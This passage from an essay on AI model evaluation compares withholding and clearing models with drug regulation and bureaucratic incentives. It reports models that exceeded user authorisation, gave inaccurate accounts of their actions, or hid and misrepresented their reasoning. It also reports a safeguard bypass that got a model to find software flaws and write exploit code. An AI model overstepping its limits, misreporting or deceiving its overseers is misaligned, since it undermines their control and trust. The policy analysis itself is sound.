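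Attacks are also hard to trace to any one model, as they were in the autumn of 2026, and an open model of equal capability may arrive only after a year of repairs. A developer can therefore use the open model's release to judge whether to keep withholding its own model more easily than to judge whether withholding it was right in the first place.

### Trials with human volunteers

Researchers can also measure uplift without releasing the model. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without it, then compare their performance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the uplift ratio as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model didn't help. Because the volunteers need only supervised access, a developer could arrange such a trial for a withheld model.

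*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, the 153-person trial mentioned earlier. The participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

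The main measure was the share of people who finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Only nine people finished, so the result is imprecise. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The trial was large enough to detect a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, but much too small to detect a doubling. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

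Some results also suggested that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

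Tests on a computer gave a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

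An evaluator who saw only the computer results would have had good reason to worry. Something similar happened in 2025, when Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to that decision. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 in one trial.

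The laboratory trial, which used models from the same period, makes it more likely that this warning overstated what novices could do in practice, but does not prove it. The trial's interval extends to 2.62, so an uplift of 2.53 is just within it.

Experts shared the worry. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Without the trial, the exaggerated expectation might have lasted for years.

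This reassurance may not last. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks. At one stage of the work, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to have the right plan, but only 12 (21%) carried it out successfully, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate among them was 41%. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

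Trials like this generally struggle to keep pace with new models. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers noted that developers launched four new leading models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He suggests running one about every six months to check the quicker tests done in between. This makes sense only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten if a trial turns out badly.

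The same researcher warns that a trial can understate the danger. For example, about 40% of participants never gave the models a picture of their work, and a determined attacker might have learned to use the models better. The trial also tested only novices, not trained teams.

Developers in a hurry run smaller trials. The company Reflection described one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's new model, Beam, or the existing model Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, that one participant's result was an outlier and that the results were not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

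A small trial that finds no clear difference between two models can't establish that they are equally safe, and even a large one couldn't establish by that comparison alone that both are harmless. Comparing each new model only with the last one can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If every model gives 20% more help than the one before, each step looks minor, but after five steps the help has grown by about 150%.

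### Models that only their developers can test

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, not because the company had concluded that criminals would gain too much from it. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its users and developers intend. The reported problems included exceeding what users had authorised and giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

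A claim that a model oversteps its instructions is easier to check in one respect than the claim about Mythos Preview, where the unknown was what attackers would do. The developer can give the model many ordinary tasks in a sealed environment and count how often it oversteps. The count would be informative as long as the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

Only OpenAI and anyone it gives access to the model can count how often it overstepped. That rate matters because people might reasonably disagree about withholding a model that overstepped once in a thousand tasks, but probably not about one that overstepped once in ten. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the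 model was to cause harm. In the same collection, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asked for independent oversight of how companies reach such decisions.

The release of a later model doesn't show whether the withheld one was dangerous either. If users find a repaired successor well behaved, the repair may have worked, or the original fault may never have mattered much. Someone would have to run both models on the same tasks to find out which.

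Even less is public about the models described in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen sources told Mills about unreleased models that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed could be released safely. Some sources said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or stop training them.

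The employees who gave the warning know far more about the models than outsiders do, and there are too many of them to dismiss as one or two disgruntled employees. They are also self-selected, since employees who thought the models were fine had less reason to contact a reporter. The article doesn't give test scores or error rates or say which models the employees meant, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the warning was correct.

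The models' abilities are easier to confirm than their dangers. Mills notes that an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone with the right software can check that proof without using the model. But to check a claim that a model deceives the people supervising it, an outsider would need the model itself, or at least complete records of what it did.

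Access to withheld models would let outside evaluators repeat the tests and report how often the models misbehaved. A company that doesn't grant access could borrow the method Anthropic used for software flaws, publishing a hash of its test results and predictions on the day it withholds a model and releasing the documents a year later. This would stop it from quietly rewriting its reasons afterwards, although it wouldn't show that the tests were any good.

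Developers can still test the models they withhold and use them to write code and do research, so evidence about how dangerous these models are keeps accumulating out of public view. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the break-in at Hugging Face supports this.

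## Pressure to warn too much

An evaluator who restricts a harmless model will probably never have to answer for it, since so little can show that the model was harmless. Critics of drug regulation have long argued that officials in this position become too cautious. Their argument has four steps:

1. When a regulator approves something dangerous, the victims are people we can name.
2. When it blocks something safe, the loss falls on a great many people, most of whom never learn what they missed.
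3. The public blames regulators for the harm it can see.
4. Regulators dislike blame, so they block too much.

The argument is about exposure, the chance that an error comes to light and people blame the evaluator for it while blame still matters to the evaluator. The evaluator with the moving cut-off became too strict because it never saw its false alarms, but fear of blame could affect even an evaluator who knew exactly which models were harmless.

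### The invisible graveyard

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* illustrates the first two steps with an imaginary boy, Tommy. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug that makes Tommy seriously ill, television crews film him in hospital and viewers blame the FDA. If Tommy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctor may never hear of the drug. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the free-market foundation FEE, the economist Alex Tabarrok places such patients in "an invisible graveyard".

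Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, recalls that his team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because such a fast approval would look terrible if anything went wrong.

One former official's story can't show how common such decisions were, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser heard something similar when they trained FDA officials in the early 1980s. When they asked why the officials wouldn't act on a best estimate of an uncertain risk, the most common answer was that nobody wanted to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had not made that mistake with thalidomide itself, since it had not approved the drug.

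Viscusi and Zeckhauser also describe a survey that asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two drugs. The old drug was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but scientists disagreed, and some put the risk as high as 1 in 50,000. Fifty-seven percent of the judges chose the old drug, mainly because they expected more legal trouble if someone died from the uncertain one. Among a million patients, that choice means 10 expected deaths instead of about 7. Like the new drug, a new AI model nearly always has a less certain risk than the existing alternative.

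The regulator's caution can also be written as a formula. A drug saves a patient with probability *i* and kills one with probability *r*. Someone who only wants to survive should take it if *i* is greater than *r*. A regulator who gives a death from the drug *w* times the weight of a death for lack of it will approve the drug only if

*i* > *w* × *r*

With *w* = 2, the regulator rejects a drug that would save 15% of patients and kill 10%, even though approving it would save a net 50 lives per 1,000 patients.

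Whether this rejection is a mistake depends on why *w* is above 1. The regulator may be avoiding blame, or may believe, as many people do, that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser set *w* to 1, which makes regulators look too strict more often than setting it to 2 would.

### The Albany editorial

Psychiatrists who release patients are in much the same position as officials who approve drugs. Steadman quotes a March 1974 editorial from an Albany newspaper about four men who had been in New York's mental hospitals. Police had arrested two of them for killing someone after their release. The third had killed himself in jail, and the fourth had shouted obscenities in a courtroom for 20 minutes. The writer concluded that hospital staff who couldn't recognise dangerous patients should not have those jobs.

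Psychiatrists were not the main cause of several of these outcomes. A judge had reluctantly released the first man because prosecutors couldn't find the victims or witnesses in his stabbing case. The second had finished a prison sentence before he spent two weeks in hospital. Two psychiatrists had just testified that the man who shouted in court was dangerous, and the judge sent him back to hospital. The public may therefore blame an evaluator for a decision that someone else made.

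The writer also wondered how much violence released patients were causing across the state, but not how many harmless people the hospitals were holding. Steadman believed that American institutions detained tens of thousands of people a year who would never have committed the violence psychiatrists predicted. No newspaper could have listed their names, because nobody knew which patients they were, and even the Baxstrom transfers revealed this for only one group.

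### Patients who made delay visible

The second step of the argument fails when people know what they are waiting for. On 11 October 1988, AIDS patients and their supporters held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA. Two weeks later, the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter agrees with the critics that the FDA takes a long time because it wants to avoid "visible mistakes". But he told the Harvard Gazette (*Prying the lid off the FDA*, 2002) that well-organised and newsworthy patients tend to get drugs sooner. Arthritis drugs, for example, get through review faster than asthma drugs, although asthma kills and hospitalises more Americans. Carpenter says this is because people with arthritis tend to be older, richer and more politically active. Delay also brings the FDA criticism. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*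 (2008), investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to complain as a review deadline approaches.

This pressure can fade quickly. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 and found that the first drugs for a disease tended to get faster reviews. After the FDA approved the AIDS drug AZT in 1987, fundraising and political pressure fell. Until at least 1992, later AIDS drugs took longer to approve, although some were arguably better.

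The FDA also became faster overall. Between 1993 and 2003, the median review time fell from 22 months to about 12 for ordinary drugs and from 14 to about 6 for priority ones. A 2014 Manhattan Institute study found that the FDA's cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs about twice as fast as the average, with no loss of safety. If that is right, the slower divisions were probably too slow, and the original argument still holds for patients who haven't organised.

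Some of the organising is also less spontaneous than it looks. *Drug Money*, a report by the American watchdog group POGO, found that patient advocates at FDA meetings often had ties to drug companies. The delays we hear about most may therefore be the ones that cost a company the most money.

Patients who speak out make the harm from delay visible without showing that the drug works. The AIDS protesters wanted access to drugs that nobody had yet shown to be safe. This kind of pressure speeds up good and bad drugs alike, so it doesn't reveal which rejections are wrong.

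The first step has exceptions too, because some approved drugs kill people without leaving identifiable victims. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist estimated that Vioxx had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths in about five years. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor could rarely say whether Vioxx had caused a particular one. Carpenter and Ting compare this with an estimate that late approval of one heart drug led to over 10,000 American deaths a year, though they warn that nobody has rigorously confirmed that figure. Both death tolls are statistical, but researchers could discover the Vioxx deaths by studying people who took the drug.

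Carpenter also gives a more generous explanation for the FDA's caution. If doctors lose confidence in new drugs, they will stop prescribing even the good ones. A disaster caused by a cleared AI model could likewise scare people away from harmless models, so an evaluator that fears visible mistakes may be protecting trust in those models as well as its own reputation.

### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

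Drug trials normally limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which limit would harm patients least for 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

They first put both mistakes on one scale, from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug harms each patient by 0.07, the average for side effects of medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug harms each patient by the severity of the disease, which they estimated from deaths and disability. They assumed even odds that a drug works and included the harm to patients during the trial. A computer can then find the trial size and the limit with the lowest expected harm.

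| Disease | Severity | Best limit on approving an ineffective drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. Tabarrok concludes that the FDA is far too conservative, and the gaps are indeed much larger for the diseases where the standard is too strict. But the five diseases where it is too lax are common, including diabetes and breast cancer, and make up about three quarters of all cases.

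This pattern can arise without fear of blame. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the usual limits came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Any single limit will be too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for milder ones. A single danger threshold for all AI models would have the same problem, because some models offer much larger benefits than others.

The result for pancreatic cancer also depends on a generous assumption. Montazerhodjat and Lo treat a wrong rejection as though it deprived patients of a complete cure, but the drugs in their model have only a small effect. If an effective drug removed a tenth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, the best limit under their formula would be about 3.5%, and the FDA would still be too strict, but only slightly.

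### Which products reach the regulator

A regulator's mistakes also depend on what companies send it. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can pay for another test, apply for approval or give up, and the regulator draws conclusions from how much the company has tested. After short testing, wrong approvals are more common among companies that can test cheaply, usually the large ones. After long testing, they are more common among smaller companies. Wrong rejections follow the opposite pattern.

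Carpenter and Ting could check only the predictions about wrong approvals, because it is almost impossible to know which drugs regulators everywhere have wrongly rejected. They looked for signs of error such as serious changes to a drug's label or its withdrawal in another country. The results broadly fit the model, but the evidence is weak in places. One predicted effect was statistically significant in a sample of 18 drugs but disappeared when they widened the sample to 34.

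The model shows why the number of rejections is a poor measure of caution. A very strict regulator may reject almost nothing because companies have stopped sending it doubtful products. Tabarrok adds that expensive trials lead companies to develop fewer drugs. An AI developer who expects a restriction might likewise remove a model's useful biology skills during training, or never build the model. The loss could be large even though no evaluator would have raised a false alarm.

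### Who loses when a harmless AI model stays private

If a developer withholds a model that would have gained ten million people $10 each, they lose $100 million in total. An attack that costs one hospital $50 million does half as much damage, but the hospital will complain much more loudly than someone who has lost $10.

Some users of Fable 5 may be in the same position as Tommy's parents. Fortune (2026) reports that the model's safeguards pass most questions about biology and cybersecurity to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A student who asks about a protein therefore gets an answer but can't tell how much better Fable 5's would have been.

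Other people who lose access do speak up. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an order from the American government, and businesses that had built on Fable 5 lost it overnight, as All Things How reported. Anthropic objected publicly. It called the security problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written evidence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Drug companies are usually more timid with the FDA, if *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* is right.

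Anthropic's customers had used Fable 5 for three days, so they knew what they had lost. In April, hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partners knew what they were missing with Mythos Preview. An evaluator who restricts a model before launch is therefore much less likely to face angry customers than one who restricts it afterwards. People may also complain less if they already have something adequate, as with AIDS drugs after AZT. A programmer who can't use a withheld model can often use a competitor's.

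The developer sees the loss most clearly. It would have collected part of each user's $10 as revenue, so losses that no single user notices add up to a large sum missing from its accounts. Its investors have as much reason to complain as investors in a delayed drug. But the accounts would look the same if the model were dangerous, so even loud complaints about lost revenue don't expose a false alarm.

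### Danger claims as publicity

Developers may also have a reason to exaggerate danger that is unrelated to blame. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is extremely powerful, and outsiders can't easily disprove this while the model stays private.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in April 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he called the restriction of Mythos Preview "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you were about to drop a bomb on them and then offering a shelter for $100 million.

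Altman runs a competitor, and his comparison is wrong about which way the money went, at least at first. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in credits, although free credits are also a good way to win customers. Four months later, OpenAI issued its own warning about GPT-6 Astra, either because it was seriously worried or because it had noticed that such warnings worked well as marketing.

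In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport argued that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently. He pointed out that in a 2024 study, GPT-4 could already exploit 87% of the known flaws it was tested on. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, a difference he considered steady progress and not a frightening leap.

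The same scores also mean that Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6. The Firefox test and Epoch AI's later comparison make it hard to believe Newport's suggestion that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

A warning can be both true and profitable, so a publicity motive doesn't show that it is false. The warning's strength as evidence depends on how readily the developer would have issued it about a harmless model. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If its developer would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, a warning raises the chance of danger to 75%. If the hope of publicity increases that 30% to 80%, a warning raises the chance only to 53%. Newport's advice makes sense in the second case, but following it in the first would discard useful evidence.

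A developer is less likely to issue false warnings if they are expensive. Withholding a model means giving up revenue, sometimes a lot of it. Fable 5 costs about twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, so Anthropic evidently expected customers to pay much more for a model of this class. It sold the public nothing comparable between April and June. Anthropic gave up less if it lacked the computing power to serve those customers anyway, as the Financial Times reported. Some sales may also have been only postponed, since the publicity in April could have helped sell Fable 5 in June. Withholding a model for two years is a more convincing sacrifice than withholding it for two months.

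Dramatic claims also attract attacks from experts. Fort began testing cheap models on Anthropic's examples within days. Newport collected other objections, including one researcher's point that the Firefox attack worked only with some common security features switched off. He also mocked Anthropic for accidentally leaking the source code of Claude Code a week before the announcement, after which researchers quickly found serious flaws in it. A company that had said nothing about dangerous hacking skills would have drawn less criticism. But critics can punish an exaggeration only if they have something to test, which gives a developer some reason to keep its claims vague.

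The best reply to the charge that developers issue warnings for publicity may be that warnings invite regulation. A developer that calls its models dangerous gives the government a reason to intervene. Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The order concerned a way around the safeguards, so the April warning may not have caused it. But the warning would have made it awkward for Anthropic to argue that models like these posed no threat to security.

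A sceptic could answer that large companies often benefit from regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Carpenter and colleagues found that larger drug companies got faster approvals. They traced up to 70% of this advantage to the FDA's familiarity with those companies and its preference for the first drugs for a disease, and found no consistent evidence that political influence was responsible. An established AI developer might therefore gain from a licensing system even without influence over the officials. But Anthropic's familiarity with the government didn't spare it from the June order, which covered only Anthropic's models.

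## Pressure to clear too much

Anthropic published a rebuttal on 12 June 2026, the day of the American government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had already examined the technique behind the order and found that other public models could discover the same software flaws without any bypass. A developer facing a restriction often knows at once what it has lost, employs people who can check the evaluator's work, and can reach the press the same day.

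People harmed by a wrong clearance rarely have these advantages. They are scattered, and they may not learn for years that an AI model played a part. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that some harms "surface slowly and attribute poorly", such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot companion. It also cites a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. By the time anyone links such a harm to a clearance, the evaluator may have changed jobs.

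An evaluator who wants to avoid trouble might therefore clear too much, which is the opposite of what critics of drug regulation expect of regulators. Economists developed this argument about other kinds of officials long before anyone evaluated AI models.

### The minimal squawk model

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, imagines a regulator who oversees an electricity company. The company's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which. The regulator receives a signal about the costs, though the signal may be wrong, and then chooses between being tough (opening a review to cut the company's prices) and being generous (doing nothing). The right choice is to be tough if costs are low and generous if they are high, but the company never prefers toughness.

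Suppose half of all regulators are able, with signals that are right 90% of the time, and half are less able, with signals that are right 60% of the time. Each regulator knows which kind she is, but nobody else does. She wants to make the right decision, and she wants an outside observer, such as a future employer, to think she is able.

In the model, the company moves first by announcing which of the regulator's decisions it will publicise. It can prove what its costs were but can't lie about them. Its best threat is to publicise every mistaken tough decision and otherwise keep quiet. If the regulator is tough and the company says nothing, the observer can therefore infer that she was right, but if she is generous, the observer never finds out whether she was.

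Suppose that both kinds of regulator simply follow their signals. The observer would then reason as follows:

| What the observer sees | Chance that the regulator is able |
| --- | --- |
| Generous decision | 50% |
| Tough decision, no complaint | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% |
| Tough decision, complaint | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% |

Now suppose the signal is that costs are low. An able regulator who is tough has a 90% chance of being right, so she can expect the observer to put her chance of being able at 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. She would get only 50% for being generous, so she has reasons of both conscience and ambition to be tough.

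For a less able regulator, the same sum is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. Toughness is still more likely to be right than generosity, but on average it damages her reputation. If she cares enough about what the observer thinks, she will sometimes ignore her signal and be generous. In this example, she starts doing this when she values a perfect reputation more than about 3.3 times as much as a correct decision.

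She can't do this every time, though. If less able regulators were always generous, only able ones would be tough, so the observer would take any tough decision, even a mistaken one, as proof of ability. A generous decision would suggest only a one-in-three chance of ability, so a less able regulator could triple the observer's estimate of that chance by being tough once. The more often she hides, the more the observer suspects generous decisions, so she hides just often enough for that suspicion to offset her remaining reason to hide.

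This limits the bias. If the able regulator's signals are right 90% of the time and the less able regulator's 60%, the less able one ignores at most about 13% of her low-cost signals, however much she cares about her reputation. Even with accuracies of 99% and 51%, the limit would be about 43%.

The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes become public. If the company exposed all of the regulator's mistakes, or none, able and less able regulators alike could follow their signals. If it exposed only mistaken generosity, less able regulators would be tough to avoid exposure, as drug officials supposedly are.

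### Electricity regulators in the 1980s

Leaver tested the model on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states between 1982 and 1990. Commissioners in these states serve fixed terms, and she used the length of the term to measure how much they worry about their reputation. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so they care more about other people's opinions. The model therefore predicts that longer terms will lead to more reviews, especially when a company's costs have been falling and a price cut may be due.

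The rival theory is capture, in which regulators serve an industry in return for favours. In Leaver's version, when the company's costs are low, it offers the regulator a bribe to be generous. Longer terms should make this easier, because the two sides have time to build trust and each can threaten to reveal their earlier deals. Capture therefore predicts fewer reviews when terms are longer.

The data were evidence against capture. In the version of the paper dated December 2006 and issued in August 2007, Leaver estimates that extending terms from five years to six raised the chance of a review in a given year by 12.4 percentage points for companies whose costs had fallen most. The extension made no difference for those whose costs had risen most, and the average effect was 6.3 points. Each extra year was also associated with household prices 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver reaches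 the same conclusion in the version published in the *American Economic Review* (2009).

Leaver calculates that the price difference saved each household about $20 a year, which looks too high. A household would have had to use about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year to save that much, and American homes of the time used roughly 9,000 to 10,000. The saving was probably closer to $6.

A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Five of the states changed their term lengths during the period, four of them to shorter terms. In those five states, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept terms of six years or more, it fell only from 57% to 25%. The difference is only weakly significant because there are so few states.

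The records didn't reliably show who had asked for a review. Companies, too, ask for reviews when they want to raise prices, and in the 1980s and 1990s formal reviews raised prices about four times as often as they lowered them. Longer terms might only have encouraged companies to ask for more reviews, but then households should have paid more, and they paid less.

Commissioners with longer terms may also open more reviews because they have more experience. Leaver doubts that this is the whole explanation. When states shortened commissioners' terms, the review rate immediately dropped by about 20 percentage points, before the commissioners could have lost any experience.

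The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* objects that Leaver ruled out only a narrow form of capture, in which companies buy favours from regulators who don't care about their reputation. Large companies can lobby and sue as well as complain, and they may later hire the regulator. If so, the company is the observer the regulator wants to impress, and it becomes hard to distinguish fear of complaints from capture. Leaver accepts that her data can't exclude a mixture of the two. This matters for AI because an evaluator's next employer may well be a developer.

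### Officials who give in to complaints

Leaver's regulator worries about her reputation, but fear of an investigation can have a similar effect. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) considers officials who hand out things, such as residence permits, that people want even when they shouldn't have them. The officials' superiors can't check every case, so they mostly investigate complaints, which come from people wrongly refused a permit rather than people wrongly given one.

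Suppose an official is 70% sure that an applicant doesn't qualify, and that the agency investigates 80% of complaints but only 10% of other cases. If she refuses, there is a 30% chance that she is wrong, so her chance of being caught in a mistake is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. If she approves, she is probably wrong, but her chance of being caught is only 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. An official who mainly wants to stay out of trouble will approve.

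Prendergast's remedy is to ignore some complaints and check more of the cases that nobody complains about. If the agency investigated 30% of complaints and 15% of other cases, refusing would carry a 9% risk and approving a 10.5% risk, so the official would have no reason to decide dishonestly. The drawback is serious, because in his model everyone who complains really was wronged, and the agency would turn most of them away. He also shows that agencies may let officials take longer over decisions, since an official who is surer of her decision has less reason to fear a complaint.

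Prendergast found signs of this behaviour in the Los Angeles police, according to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*. Until 1998 the department investigated 50% to 70% of complaints against officers. It then began to investigate all of them and made complaining easier. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999, and the number of officers fired rose from about 13 a year to 55 in 1998. Drug arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Prendergast describes officers who drove through poor neighbourhoods and waved instead of stopping to confront suspects.

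Drug arrests are a good example because a dealer whom the police leave alone won't complain, and there may be no particular victim to complain either. But some of the new restraint was probably welcome. Shootings involving officers fell by 45% in 1998, and officers may have been right not to make some of the missing arrests. Gang violence rose in the same years, which Prendergast blames on the change in policing, though evidence from a single city can't rule out other causes.

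Complaints don't always have this effect. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that complaints improve an official's decisions when the people complaining want the same outcome as the official's superiors, and can make those decisions worse otherwise. An AI developer wants some of what the public wants, such as avoiding a disaster caused by its model, but it also wants to sell the model.

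### What a developer can prove

The company in Leaver's model knows its true costs, but an AI developer knows much more about what its system can do than about what criminals would do with it.

The dispute over Fable 5 shows how useful the first kind of knowledge can be. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company gave them the same tasks. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

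An outside expert agreed that the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She said the researchers had found the flaws by asking what any defender would ask, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

This was strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration revealed nothing special about Fable 5, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe, because someone might have found a different, more serious way past the safeguards. Anthropic expected people to eventually find methods that unlock a wide range of attacks.

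Leaver's company can't bluff, and Prendergast assumes that an investigation always finds the truth. He makes this assumption to exclude "nuisance complaints" from people who know the official was right. Neither assumption fits a claim about what criminals would have done with a model they never had. A developer can dispute any such claim with little risk of being proved wrong, and it may sincerely believe its objections. But if developers object to every restriction, a sensible observer will learn nothing about the evaluator from one more objection, so the evaluator will have less reason to fear it.

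The threat of a complaint is strongest where the developer can rerun the evaluator's test. A cautious evaluator might respond by restricting a model only when it can demonstrate a danger that the developer could reproduce. It would then tend to clear models whose dangers are harder to demonstrate, such as helping novices in a biology laboratory, where a good trial can take more than a year.

Clearing a model also hides an AI evaluator's mistakes less well than inaction hides those of Leaver's electricity regulator. The company's costs stay private if the regulator does nothing, but once a model is cleared, millions of people can start looking for what the evaluator missed.

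Organised parties, including powerful companies, sometimes complain about a clearance as well. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release of Fable 5 and that nobody had objected. Two days after the release, Amazon telephoned officials with its report, and by the next morning at least five other companies had called too. Leaver would expect this to reduce the bias, and she recommends giving a voice to groups with opposing interests. But Amazon invests in Anthropic and is its main cloud provider, and Amazon's interests differ from those of the scattered people whom a dangerous model might harm.

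The outcome doesn't look like a simple victory for the complaining developer, because the final arrangement was stricter than the one the government had let pass on 9 June. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. When that failed, the government issued an order, which an evaluator without legal powers could not have done. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, having added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

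Arguing may even have hurt Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company, instead of dismissing the problem, had fixed it or paused access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports.

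### Access, approval and payment

A developer can also influence an outside evaluator less openly, because the evaluator usually needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account. METR had accepted the same condition in November 2025 when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged the model to be low-risk.

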